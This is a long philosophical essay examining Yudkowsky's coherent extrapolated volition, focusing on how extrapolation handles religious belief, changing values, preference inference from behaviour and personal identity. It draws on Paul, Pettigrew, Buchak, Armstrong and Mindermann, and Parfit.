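There may be no such standard, but a more worrying possibility is that there are many. Suppose *s* is "obey the elders". A more obedient Fred, asked what wisdom is, would say that it is obeying the elders. If *s* is instead "trust nobody", a more suspicious Fred would endorse that. Both standards satisfy the equation, which gives no reason to prefer either one.

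Yudkowsky's alternative begins with changes that are supposed to need no standard of wisdom:

1. Give Fred more knowledge and more time to think. Call the result Fred-1.
2. Ask Fred-1 what wisdom is. Call the answer wisdom-1.
3. Make Fred-1 wiser by that standard, which gives Fred-2, and ask him in turn.
4. Repeat until the answer stops changing.

Yudkowsky compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain "from the foothills of your current self", without help from the volition at the top. The final standard satisfies the same equation as the circular ones, but Fred reached it by steps, each an improvement by a standard that an earlier Fred had chosen.

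That is a gain, though it does not guarantee a single end point. If knowledge and thought did not weaken his respect for the elders, Fred would say "obey the elders" in the first round and in every later one. "Thought faster" is not entirely free of standards either, since somebody has to say what counts as thinking better. Yudkowsky allows that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. This is easier to accept for a species choosing among pleasant futures than for Fred, who wanted to know what *he* would think.

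Yudkowsky has further reasons for not handing the question to a wise minority. He thinks weighting people by wisdom resembles disenfranchisement. He also worries that our best people might not be good enough. We would then have to extrapolate them further, and if we could do that, we might as well extrapolate everyone.

### Growing up with others

Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include people's interactions with each other, rather than show "the person you'd become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". He argues that a model without these interactions would be less realistic and would leave out some of the social forces that make people nicer.

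The first reason is weak by itself, since an extrapolation isn't a forecast. The second depends on who the other people are. Perhaps the better argument is that isolation would itself affect the person being extrapolated. Long solitary confinement damages people, and most of what Fred cares about involves somebody else. If he spent fifty years alone considering whether to forgive Steve, he would have nobody to tell him that he was dwelling on his grievances.

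Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows how much other people contribute to a person's extrapolated volition. A six-month-old has no wish to become any particular kind of person, and Frankfurt classes all very young children as wantons. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine extrapolating the infant's volition in isolation might produce a kind of super-infant that had never wanted to become an ordinary human being. The idea that babies should turn into people is in their genes and their parents' minds, not in their own psychology. He thinks that taking infants off that course would mean following a philosophical argument to a disastrous conclusion, though he allows that some later civilisation might ask who we are to judge. He mentions a possible minimum, under which a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further.

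An infant gets most of its wants from the people around it. An adult starts with more of their own, but how many of those last depends on details the essay doesn't specify.

One question is who Fred grows up with. For humanity's CEV, "together" presumably means everyone, with each person changing as the others do. If we are asking only about Fred, it could mean his islanders, people he would choose, or the whole world. Including Steve is a problem, because an extrapolated Steve may have stopped hurting anyone, and Fred would then make peace with a man who does not exist.

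The number of years matters as well. Yudkowsky mentions fifty when he explains the method, but only as an illustration. Suppose Fred's willingness to forgive is 40 on a scale of 100, and every year he moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the people around him. After *n* years, 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains, so it halves in about seven years and shrinks to half of one per cent after fifty. Fred would then be just below 80 among gentle people who average 80, or just above 10 among vengeful people who average 10. Real people resist more than this and influence their neighbours in return. Even so, if Fred is at all impressionable, the result of a long extrapolation may depend more on the people around him than on what he was like at the start.

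A shorter extrapolation may miss what Yudkowsky most wants from it. He recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he wants the extrapolation to run until people gasp at something they now think normal. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. But there is no clear sign that any such shock is the last, and people who had grown up for another fifty years might be appalled by something else.

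Yudkowsky says that CEV may judge some ways in which ideas spread through a culture as "not worth extrapolating", and that it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. Few people would object to leaving out the show, but it is less obvious whether to leave out advertising, gossip or the village preacher. Whoever decides is choosing part of Fred's upbringing. Presumably a more knowledgeable Fred is supposed to decide, as he does with the definition of wisdom, but he would then be choosing his influences before they had shaped him.

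### Experience that changes wants without giving reasons

Growing up also includes things that happen to people. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her main example from ordinary life is having a child. In a more fanciful example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say that it is marvellous and that you can't understand until you try. But they are judging it as vampires, so you can't tell from their delight whether you should want it now.

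Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it. They don't know what the outcome would be like, and the choice would change the values they were using to judge it. She suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to find out who they would become.

An extrapolation faces a slightly different problem. The machine might predict exactly how Fred would feel as a father, but no argument would have produced the feeling. A father loves his daughter because he has lived with her, and he could not have given his childless self a reason that amounted to that love. Fred may be content after growing up for fifty years with children or without them, and neither version of him would have made a mistake that the other could point out. The pill that changes a person's values also works without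 reasons, yet most people think a father's love has a better claim to count than whatever the pill produces, and it is hard to say why. One difference might be that Fred approved of the change beforehand, but many devoted parents never wanted children until they had them.

Richard Pettigrew replies that decision theory can handle this problem. A person who does not know how much he would value being a parent can treat that as another uncertainty and estimate it from the evidence, including what parents report. The change in values is harder to handle, and Pettigrew takes it up in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the choice somewhat like a decision for a group made up of a person's past, present and future selves, and combines their values in a weighted average.

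In a made-up case without past selves, Fred now values a childless life at 6 and fatherhood at 2. His later self will still value a childless life at 6 if he stays childless, but will value fatherhood at 9 if he becomes a father. If his present self has a weight of *w* and his later self 1 − *w*, childlessness scores 6 whatever the weights are. Fatherhood scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*, which is more than 6 only if *w* is below three sevenths. Fred therefore stays childless if the weights are equal, but has the child if his present self has a weight of 0.4 and his later self 0.6.

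This gives an extrapolation a definite way to handle wants that a person acquires without being argued into them. It gives some weight to those wants and some to the person's present ones. But the result depends on the weights, *w*, and Pettigrew does not claim that rationality fixes one correct set for everybody. If Fred sets the weights himself, two equally reasonable versions of him can choose different weights and end up with different lives. The method also needs some limit on which future selves may enter the average, or a future addict's strong desire for a drug could outweigh what the person wants now, while sober.

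### People who do not wish to be kinder

The argument against killing Steve relied on Fred's hope of becoming a better person, which other people may not share. Yudkowsky imagines an objector who thinks that most of humanity are rotten bastards. He replies that the objector must be comparing them with some picture of people being nicer, and that a human brain produced that picture. The extrapolation is supposed to go through the part of a person that reacts to a bad outcome with "Yuck", not the part that thought up the outcome. He replies similarly to the idea of extrapolating compassion and leaving out hatred. Anyone who proposes this has already judged that compassion is better, and Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements than build in the conclusion.

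This is a good answer to the objector, who evidently has the ability, but it doesn't show that the people he complains about have it or use it to the same effect. Yudkowsky admits this. Perhaps only a fifth of humanity is nice, or would become nice when extrapolated, and that fifth supplies all the famous examples that the rest enjoy hearing about. The majority might then arrange for the minority to grow up selfish too, and growing up together would make people worse.

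Yudkowsky refuses to build in a safeguard against this, because a programmer who adjusts the procedure until it gives the right answer might as well not have a procedure. The programmers may only decline to go ahead. They could then try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). He thinks anyone who tried sixteen to find a good one would have demanded too little of themselves at the start.

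Extrapolating a single person's volition can also lead to harm, with no majority involved. Suppose Fred hates Steve, knows it and approves. Steps 1 and 2 of the original argument are then false of him, and a procedure that made him more the person he wished to be might make him better at hating. Knowledge, thought or good company could still change him, but if they don't, his extrapolated volition includes killing Steve. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen. He would decline to help people do some things even if those things were part of their coherent volitions, and he thinks it proper for a CEV to decline too. That protects Steve, but the protection comes from other people's values, not Fred's. Fred may even regard his hatred as a duty to his ancestors, and any wish to be free of it as a temptation.

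## Beliefs a person would refuse to give up

A man who regards his hatred as a duty to his ancestors probably believes something about them, for example that they are watching him. If the belief is false, the condition "knew more" removes it, but whether the hatred goes too depends on how he came to connect the two. Many of the strongest wants people have rest on beliefs they would never willingly give up, and the clearest cases are religious.

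### Three ways a want can depend on a belief

Fred wants box A only as a means to the diamond, so he drops that want once he learns the diamond is elsewhere. A want can also presuppose a belief. A person who wants to please a god can succeed only if that god exists. A belief can also be part of what a person wants. Someone who wants to live as a believer wants to hold the belief itself, along with the prayers and the company of other believers.

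A single practice can depend on a belief in any of these ways. Suppose Fred's sister Marta fasts for a week each spring in honour of the sea god. She might have any of three reasons:

- Means: she wants the fishing boats to come home, and she thinks the god calms the water for people who fast.
- Presupposition: she wants to please the god, whatever the weather does.
- Part of the want: she wants to be someone who trusts the god and lives accordingly, as her mother did.

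Real believers probably have a mixture of these reasons, and a visitor would see the same fast in each case. But the reasons lead to different results when the extrapolation changes Marta's beliefs.

### If the god does not exist

If Marta fasts as a means of bringing the boats home, her case resembles the diamond. If she knew the truth, she would stop fasting but still want the boats home, so someone could help her by working on the hulls or the weather forecast.

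If pleasing the god is her goal and not a means to something else, there is no other goal to redirect her towards. She might find a substitute, such as honouring the sea or the people who taught her to fast, but as with Fred's word "heat", the new information does not tell her which one to adopt, and she may not want any of them.

If believing is part of what Marta wants, the informed Marta can't have it, because she knows there is no god. On the example model, her volition would then contain no wish to live as a believer, but only because the extrapolation had made that life impossible for her. The advice model does better because it asks what the informed Marta wants for the actual Marta, who still believes. The informed Marta might want people to leave her alone.

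She might also want someone to tell her if the god does not exist. A life of trust in the god could mean trusting a god who is really there, or just the experience of trusting, with its songs and its calm. Many believers want the first and would be horrified to learn they had only the second. Paul told the Corinthians that if Christ had not risen, their faith was in vain. Someone who agrees with Paul wants their belief to be true, so keeping them comfortably mistaken would not give them what they want.

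A person can also keep a want after giving up the belief that produced it. Yudkowsky's Fred still hopes to be free of hatred after he stops believing the myth of celestial beings that inspired the hope. Similarly, Marta may have learned to share her catch because a priest said the god was counting, and she may keep sharing it after she decides that no god is counting. A procedure that deleted every want that a false belief helped produce would delete many ordinary, decent wants.

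### If the god exists

Yudkowsky's essay allows that more knowledge could lead people to religion, though discussions of extrapolation often assume it can only take religion away. If the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an ancient book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, are "truly the source of all goodness and light", he tells the reader, "you're covered." People who knew more would know this, so the extrapolation would follow the book without any programmer writing it in. He does not expect this to happen. He also considers that extrapolated people might refuse to let a machine without an immortal soul predict them, in which case the attempt should fail harmlessly.

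If Marta's god exists and does calm the water, she keeps fasting to get calm water, though she may learn that one day works as well as seven. If she wants to please him, she learns what pleases him, which may not be fasting. So even if her religion is true, learning more about her god could change her practices as much as learning that he doesn't exist.

The result is stranger if Marta wants to live by trust without proof. The informed Marta knows that the god exists and no longer has to trust that he does, so she loses what she valued even though she was right. The advice model again gives a better answer, because the informed Marta can want the actual Marta to carry on as before.

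Yudkowsky's assurance depends on the machine being able to discover religious truth. Marta's priest might say that the god reveals himself only to people who pray. If the priest is right, a machine that relied on public evidence could reason carefully and still wrongly conclude that the god doesn't exist. Believers therefore have reason to ask what counts as knowledge before they agree to the condition "knew more".

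Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers agree for another reason. They worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, but they expect that enough extrapolation would lead everyone to accept Islam. So they advise him to extrapolate to medium distance, past today's muddled opposition. If the design needed someone to inspect the result before the machine acted on it, Yudkowsky would urge them to add plenty of safeguards against meddling, because he would not want them to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists".

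This shows how people with opposed beliefs can endorse the same procedure, because each side expects it to prove them right. But their agreement is poor evidence that either side would accept a result it didn't like, and Yudkowsky's wish to keep the result from the programmers suggests he expects they wouldn't.

### Refusing to look

Some people would reject the procedure because they don't want anyone to test their beliefs. Fred's volition is muddled because his refusal to consider box B conflicts with his indignation at finding box A empty.

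Marta might not have this conflict even if she refuses to discuss whether the god exists. She might say that she has given her word, that she will keep the fast whatever anyone discovers, and that she will have no complaint if there is no god. If she means it, her volition is not muddled, because she wants to keep the fast whether or not the god exists. The extrapolation should then leave the fast in place.

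In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more moderate kind of commitment. She argues that faith requires a person to stop looking for further evidence and act as if the claim is true, but not to believe it more firmly than their evidence supports. For example, a man with faith in his wife may think it very likely, but not certain, that she is faithful, and he doesn't hire a detective to make sure.

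Marta has to answer a result by the statistician I. J. Good. In standard expected utility theory, a person who can get evidence without giving anything up, and will use it sensibly, never does worse on average by getting it before deciding. Suppose Marta is considering a lifelong vow that would be worth 10 to her if her god exists and −20 if he doesn't, while refusing is worth 0. If she gives his existence a probability of 0.9, vowing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If she could learn the truth first, she would vow only if he existed, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so learning the truth is worth 2 to her. If waiting would lose her more than 2, she should vow now.

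At a probability of 0.7, vowing now is worth 1 and learning first is worth 7, so she should be willing to give up as much as 6 to learn first. She gains less from further evidence when her existing evidence is better. *Can faith ever be rational* (2013), from the American public radio station KNKX, summarises these conditions and adds that further evidence may be inconclusive or misleading, and that a person who delays may lose a marriage or a religious life altogether. Buchak argues that, on a more permissive theory of rationality, faith can be rational even when a person would lose nothing by gathering more evidence.

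Buchak adds in *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence* that a person with faith keeps acting on the claim after evidence against it turns up. This sounds like Marta, but in *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Buchak explains that she did not mean faith is rational without a sufficiently high degree of confidence. She defends people who commit when the odds are good and then don't reopen the question at every setback. Someone who would keep the fast at any odds needs a different defence, perhaps that the fast is worth keeping even if there is no god.

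Most of these reasons for stopping the search have little force against an extrapolation. The machine can check whether the god exists without making Marta postpone her vow, and misleading clues are not a danger if its answer is correct. So faith of Buchak's kind gives Marta a reason to object to repeated interruptions with doubts, but little reason to keep the truth from her idealised self. An exception would be a vow never to check, even through somebody else. The procedure would then have to establish which facts Marta wanted it to use before adding any, as it would for the conductor who auditions violinists behind a screen.

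It may be hard to tell whether Marta's commitment is unconditional. People often say "I would believe whatever happened" when they mean they are confident that nothing will disprove the belief. Modelling her reaction to the news could help. If the modelled Marta feels cheated, the real Marta is closer to the indignant Fred than she thought.

### Believers who want other people converted

Marta's fast affects hardly anyone else, but online discussions of CEV have concentrated on believers who want to change other people. One participant observed that many followers of the major faiths want others converted, by force if necessary, either because their religion commands it or to save the others from hell. If there is no hell, a believer who wants only to save people from it has no reason to convert them. Wanting to obey a god also presupposes that the god exists, but a believer who wants to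 live among people of the same faith may still want this after losing belief in the command.

Another participant held that false beliefs become irrelevant after extrapolation. The first replied that such beliefs remain very relevant to the actual people who hold them, who would have to live in a world arranged to suit someone else's values. He meant people who openly value faith above evidence and might not change their minds in the lifetime of the universe. The second said that if a mind was that incompatible with the truth, he was willing to ignore its preferences in the real world and make the person happy in a simulation. The first answered that the second had given no evidence that such people were rare, or even a minority.

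By answering this way, the defender can no longer claim to be giving these people what they want. A missionary who wants to save his neighbours would not get his wish from a pleasant simulation in which he only seemed to save them. Like the glass diamond, the simulation would be a fake, and he would say so if he could see what had been done to him.

The same defender had a better argument about consent. A critic had said that removing false beliefs would erase all but the weakest theology, and that many people would die to prevent this. The defender replied that these people want to keep their beliefs only because they think them true, and would welcome more knowledge if they could recognize it as knowledge. This is probably right about many believers. But Marta may agree that true beliefs should replace false ones and still deny that the machine has the true ones. She would then accept the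 principle but not its application to her god, and she has consented only if she accepts both.

People also disagree about which wants depend on religion. In another discussion, one participant said that opponents of gay marriage value preventing it directly and would not change their minds with more information. Another replied that most of them hold this value partly because they think God told them to, so learning that there was no such god should make a difference. If that belief is only part of the reason, losing it may not change their minds. Someone who learned to disapprove from scripture may still disapprove without it, just as Marta still shares her catch.

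The critic of forced conversion proposed a useful check on such predictions. Anyone confident in predicting other people's extrapolated values should be equally willing to write those values in by hand. He also asked whether the defender expected the procedure to overturn as many of his own important values as of other people's. A person who expects it to correct only other people may be predicting its results from his own opinions.

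### The size of the religious majority

An atheist who writes about AI has complained that his colleagues forget how many people are religious. He estimated that of 8 billion people, 2.38 billion are Christian, 1.81 billion Muslim, 1.16 billion Hindu and 507 million Buddhist. These total about 5.86 billion, or 73%. He estimated that no more than 1.2 billion, or 15%, have no religious affiliation, and concluded that more than 80% of people are religious to some degree.

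His figure for the unaffiliated looks too low. In *Religiously unaffiliated population change*, a demographic study for the Pew Research Center, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) counted 1.9 billion unaffiliated people in 2020, or 24% of the world's population, up from 23% in 2010. That leaves about 76% with a religious affiliation.

But affiliation is an imperfect guide to belief. According to Hackett and colleagues, 54% of unaffiliated adults in the United States believe in God or a universal spirit. About two-thirds of the world's unaffiliated people live in China, where 21% of unaffiliated adults burn incense to worship deities at least a few times a year. So the claim that over 80% of people are religious to some degree may be true, even though the estimate that 15% are unaffiliated is wrong. Either way, if most religious people would reject a procedure, most people might reject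 it.

The atheist's main argument is that if AI systems can't serve what devout religious people want, nobody has solved the problem of making them serve human values. For a devout Christian or Muslim, nothing a machine could do in this life matters as much as getting to heaven, and no machine can observe who gets there. A devout Buddhist may want help escaping the cycle of rebirth and caring less about preferences. The atheist says he is no more than 70% confident in any of his arguments.

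The argument is too demanding in one respect. A machine can't be faulted for failing to help people reach heaven if there is no heaven, and if there is one, a machine that knew how people get there would presumably help. The difficulty is that we don't know whether heaven exists. A machine that wrongly dismissed it might deprive a believer of everything they cared about, so the believer has good reason to demand more certainty than Fred needs about the boxes.

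A commenter worried about the opposite, that a machine might take people's attachment to faith at face value and lock them into beliefs they would otherwise have outgrown. He tentatively suggested that it could teach people to reason well, after which they might give up false beliefs by themselves. Many people leave the religion they grew up in. Hackett and colleagues report that the unaffiliated share of the United States population rose by 13 percentage points in ten years. The rise shows that religious identity can change quickly, but not that better reasoning caused the change.

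### Where beliefs end and values begin

So far we could identify which of Marta's beliefs was false and which want depended on it. One participant in a discussion of CEV doubted that this was possible for everyone. His example was a man known online for an elaborate theory that each day is really four days happening at once. He said that if the man's delusions were removed, probably not much would be left, with no uniquely correct way to extrapolate him. He concluded that the man was "effectively not salvageable".

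Another participant rightly warned him against using common sense to predict the output of a process that nobody yet knew how to specify, and he agreed that he should be much less certain. A man with a strange theory of time may still like soup, miss his brother and want people to listen to him. But if he wants them to listen because he thinks he alone understands time, that want may be very hard to separate from the theory.

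A contributor in 2007 thought that everyone has this problem to some extent. He argued that most human goals contain further beliefs and expectations, and that if you keep removing them you are left with biological drives, which animals have too. When someone we love dies, we miss their memories, hopes and opinions, including the mistaken ones, rather than their particular mixture of drives. An identical twin might carry on the same genetic combination, but that would be no comfort. Replacing all of a person's beliefs with the machine's would therefore discard what we value in them, unless somebody could say exactly which beliefs to replace.

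Correcting a false belief can leave everything a person values intact, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. But "replace the false beliefs" is an incomplete instruction, because a belief may be more than a factual claim. Marta's belief that the god is good, for example, seems to be partly a claim about what he does and partly an expression of love.

The separation of beliefs from values can fail even in expected utility theory, because different pairs of probabilities and values can have the same product. Suppose the fast is worth nothing to Marta if there is no god. She might think there is a 0.1 probability that he exists and value honouring him at 90, or think the probability is 0.9 and value honouring him at 10. The fast has an expected value of 9 either way, so she gives up other things worth 8 to keep it.

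Suppose the god exists and the extrapolation raises her probability that he does to 1. If she values honouring him at 90, she would give up her brother's place on a boat, which she values at 50. If she values honouring him at 10, she wouldn't. Her present choices about the fast look the same in both cases, even though her volitions differ.

One could try to separate Marta's beliefs from her values by looking at her other choices, such as whether she would bet a fish on the god's existence. That works only if a fish is worth as much to her with a god as without one, and possessions might matter less to her in a world with a god. One forum participant went further and treated probabilities partly as a measure of how much a person cares about each way the world might be. On that view, the machine should correct mistakes in Marta's reasoning, but replacing her probabilities with the truth would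 also replace some of her preferences.

Other participants thought people were looking for the separation between beliefs and desires in the wrong place. One compared the search to asking for a car's yield strength, the stress at which a material permanently bends. A car has no single yield strength, but with enough data and the right formula, one can still answer questions about the car. Similarly, there might be a good rule for improving a whole mind even if its beliefs and desires can't be neatly divided. Another participant expected extrapolation to resemble medicine, which has many treatments that work but no unified theory of healing. Both suggestions are reasonable, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an improvement or a cure.

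### What behaviour cannot settle

It might seem that a machine could separate Marta's wants from her mistakes if it watched her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine the answer. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and failures of reasoning. If π is the person's complete pattern of behaviour, any pair that satisfies

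*p*(R) = π

fits everything an observer could see. Many pairs do. For any R at all, there is some planner that produces π from it. Three extreme descriptions of Marta fit her fast perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She values exactly the actions she performs, and her planner always picks the most valuable one.
- She hates exactly the actions she performs, and her planner always picks the worst one.

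More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what Marta would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't help either. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Marta's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour, and the three extreme descriptions are barely more complex than that. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible description, on which she wants the boats home and is mistaken about the weather, to take a longer program, because it has to specify her wants and her errors separately.

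Reversing both the rewards and the planner also gives a description about as simple as the sensible one, in which Marta wants the boats to sink and consistently fails to make that happen. The simplicity argument is less strict than the proof, because someone could design a computer language in which the sensible description was very short, though they would first have to know which description was sensible.

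Without further assumptions, a machine could serve Marta badly. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

An answer to this result has to add assumptions that the behaviour does not show, or use another kind of evidence. One common assumption is that people usually choose what they value and make random errors, but real errors are often systematic. If Marta repeats the same mistake every spring, the machine will conclude that she likes the result. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more recent method that assumes people are close to this kind of rationality and learns how they plan from supervised examples. Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which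 they are not.

Yudkowsky's machine would have more evidence, since he imagines that it might read a person's entire brain state. A participant in one of the forum discussions suspected that preferences depend on a mind's inner workings, so that two people could behave identically in every situation and still want different things. If so, a brain scan might rule out the possibility that Marta secretly wants the boats to sink. Someone would still have to decide which of the processes it showed were her values and which were her errors.

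Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions" and point out that people must already share some of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Almost everyone thinks the man who reaches for bleach has made a mistake and does not want to drink poison. But Marta's neighbours think she fasts for a good reason, while an atheist visitor thinks she fasts out of superstition. They would need to settle that disagreement before agreeing on which parts of her to correct.

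## Whether the changed person is still the person being asked

Suppose the atheist visitor turns out to be right about the sea god. A machine models a version of Marta who knows this and asks that version what she wants. The real Marta may object that a woman without her faith is not her, so that woman's wishes don't show what Marta wants.

Someone could say the same about a political ideal or a family loyalty. In steps, the argument runs:

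1. An idealised self's answer counts for me only because it is my own answer.
2. Some of my beliefs and commitments make me who I am.
3. Extrapolation removes some of those beliefs and commitments.
4. A person without them is someone else.
5. So the idealised self's answer is not mine and does not count for me.

Extrapolation does remove such beliefs from many people, because people often build their lives on false beliefs and extrapolation removes those. But it removes them only from a model of the person. On the advice model, the actual Marta goes on believing and fasting while the machine consults a better-informed version of her. So she can complain that somebody else is speaking in her name, but not that the procedure destroys her.

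The first premise explains why a machine would consult an informed Marta instead of the wisest person on the islands. It also fits the examples that make extrapolation attractive. Loeb describes wanting to see a man hanged, then losing that desire on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The change looks like progress, but the person who learns the fact is obviously the person who had the desire. Such a case can't show whether progress alone gives the new attitude its standing or it also matters whose attitude it is.

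The conclusion follows only if "me" and "someone else" keep the same meaning from one step to the next, and they have several meanings.

### What "the same person" can mean

Philosophers who write about personal identity usually mean numerical identity, the relation that makes the girl who learned to mend nets and the woman who now fasts the same individual. *What makes me the person I am*, a philosophical essay, contrasts this with qualitative identity, the properties a person would have to mention in a full answer to "Who am I?" Marta would mention her faith but probably not her height. The properties that matter most for an objection about whose wishes count are the commitments through which she values her life and decides what is worth doing. Many philosophers follow Christine Korsgaard in calling these a person's practical identity.

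The philosopher Derek Parfit was more interested in psychological continuity. Beck (1989) explains in *Parfit and the Russians* that this consists of overlapping chains of psychological connectedness. Direct links, such as memories, character traits and projects, connect two stages of a life, and their number can vary. Continuity requires only the chain, so an old woman may be continuous with a girl whose days she has entirely forgotten.

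| Case | One individual? | Psychologically continuous? | Same practical identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta forgets a cousin's name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marta gradually loses her faith over ten years | Yes | Yes | No, by her present account |
| Marta wakes up with a stranger's memories and character | Disputed | No | No |
| A woman on another island shares all of Marta's commitments | No | No | Much the same |

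If "someone else" means a different individual, the fourth premise is false. If Marta lost her faith, she would still own her boat and owe her debts, and people would accept her saying "I used to fast."

Continuity doesn't support the premise either if the change is gradual. Suppose Fred has fifty commitments and each year of education replaces one of them. He keeps forty-nine of the fifty, or 98%, from one year to the next. After fifty years he has none of his original commitments, even though each year was continuous with the one before. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an extrapolated agent, which results from changes that start with the actual person, from an idealised agent, which only needs certain ideal characteristics, however they are reached. Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates, so it can preserve continuity by moving in small steps. A specification such as "knows everything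 and thinks infinitely fast" would not guarantee continuity.

But continuity doesn't show that Fred's successor speaks for him, because it is too easy to preserve. Fifty small steps could also lead Fred to cruelty or heroin.

If "someone else" means a person with a different practical identity, the second and fourth premises are true more or less by definition. The first premise then means that an answer counts for me only if it comes from somebody who shares all my defining commitments. In that case, I could never learn that I had been mistaken about anything central. Suppose a father has spent ten years campaigning to prove that his son is innocent. If he found out that the son was guilty, he might well say that he was no longer the same man. Yet what he would then want still seems highly relevant to whether he should spend another ten years campaigning.

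Practical identity may matter in a more modest way. Dorsey, in *The Normative Significance of Self*, argues that facts about who a person is strengthen existing reasons for action but do not create new ones. If the sea god does not exist, Marta has no reason to please him, and her faith cannot create one. But anyone has some reason to keep up a custom that a parent loved, and that reason may be stronger for Marta because of who she is. On this view, an informed adviser should still take her identity into account after the belief has gone, although the belief itself cannot override the advice.

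### The Russian who disowned his future self

In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young nineteenth-century Russian makes Marta's objection about himself, years in advance. He expects to inherit vast estates and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard the man who asks for her consent as "his corrupted later self".

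In time his ideals fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she thinks only the young man could release her from the promise and he no longer exists. Parfit approves, because he thinks that if connectedness comes in degrees, it makes sense to speak of earlier and later selves within one life, and a promise to one of them need not be a promise to the next.

Beck replies that the husband still has his memories, traits and projects after losing his socialism. The wife made her promise to the whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so if some of that man remains, he may have some right to release her from it.

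Beck shows that the young man's own position also has a problem. On Parfit's view, one self's promise cannot bind another. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young socialist has signed away someone else's inheritance. Marta would face the same difficulty if she took a lifelong vow and also held that losing her faith would end her. The woman who lived on afterwards would never have taken the vow. Marta can't deny her a say on the grounds that she is a different person and also expect the vow to bind her for life.

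Beck then turns to the wife. Parfit says that connectedness weakens considerably over twenty years, so if that is long enough to produce a new husband, it may also have produced a new wife, whom the old promise does not bind. Even if she has not changed, the standard marriage vow ends when a spouse dies, and Parfit compares the husband's change to death. She would then be his widow, while the document requires his wife's consent. Parfit notes that one can promise to help a person and all their future selves, which would preserve the marriage in this second case. But no wording lets a self bind its own successors. Anyone who says that losing an ideal ends a person has to explain what happens to that person's other agreements.

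The young Russian also fears a particular kind of change. He expects to be corrupted, presumably by growing fond of owning land. Suppose instead that he lost his faith in socialism because he watched a neighbour give away an estate and saw moneylenders take every field from the peasants within two years. The promise he extracted from his wife covers this case too, but it is much less clear that he would have wanted her to keep it. He could have got most of what he wanted by asking her to ignore him if he became greedy, without any theory about when he would cease to exist. His instruction depends on a judgement about why his ideals would fade and whether that would make him worse.

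### What people say about changes of character

Most people seem to mix judgements about identity with judgements about better and worse. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine someone who loses or changes one part of the mind, such as memory, perception or moral conscience. People judged moral traits more important to identity than any other part. This finding supports the premise that some commitments make us who we are, and it seems to be a problem for a procedure that may change moral opinions.

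Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) shows that the direction of the change matters as well. Gage was a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. Tobia told some participants about a kind man who becomes cruel, and others about a cruel man who becomes kind. Participants were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel.

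In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tended to attribute a change to someone's "true self" when they themselves approved of it. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether a trait was good, they also tended to disagree about whether it belonged to the true self.

A defender of CEV could welcome these results. If extrapolation makes Fred kinder, most people would presumably regard him as still Fred, or even as more himself than before. The results don't help with Marta, though. An atheist is likely to say that she became her true self when she lost her faith, and her priest that she stopped being her true self. Each is partly expressing an opinion of the faith, so we couldn't use their answers as independent evidence of whether losing it was an improvement.

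The participants were also classifying characters in short stories, and did not have to decide who could act on anyone's behalf. A person may say that the cruel Gage is "not the same man" and still expect him to repay what he borrowed before he turned cruel.

### Losing a faith and growing up

People who have actually lost a faith tend to talk both as if they were the same person as before and as if they had become someone else. A woman may say that she was wrong to believe, which makes sense only if she is the same person who believed. She may also say that she is a different person now, while still expecting to owe the debts she had before. She remembers the prayers and why they mattered, and she may find that her patience and temper have not changed.

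Marta can't look forward in the same way. She has no memory of living without the god and may be unable to imagine any reason that would lead her to live that way. So she might not recognise herself in the older woman, even if the older woman readily recognised Marta as her younger self.

Looking back, Yudkowsky says that at sixteen he made an enormous philosophical blunder about how morality works, and that it took him until twenty to admit that choosing an AI's morality was a problem at all. He can see the foundations of extrapolated volition in the younger self who first looked for a solution, but he finds that self so distant that he sometimes can't guess what that self was thinking. If a few years of thought can make a person's earlier self this hard for him to recognize, a failure of recognition is weak evidence both that the two are different people and that the earlier one was wrong.

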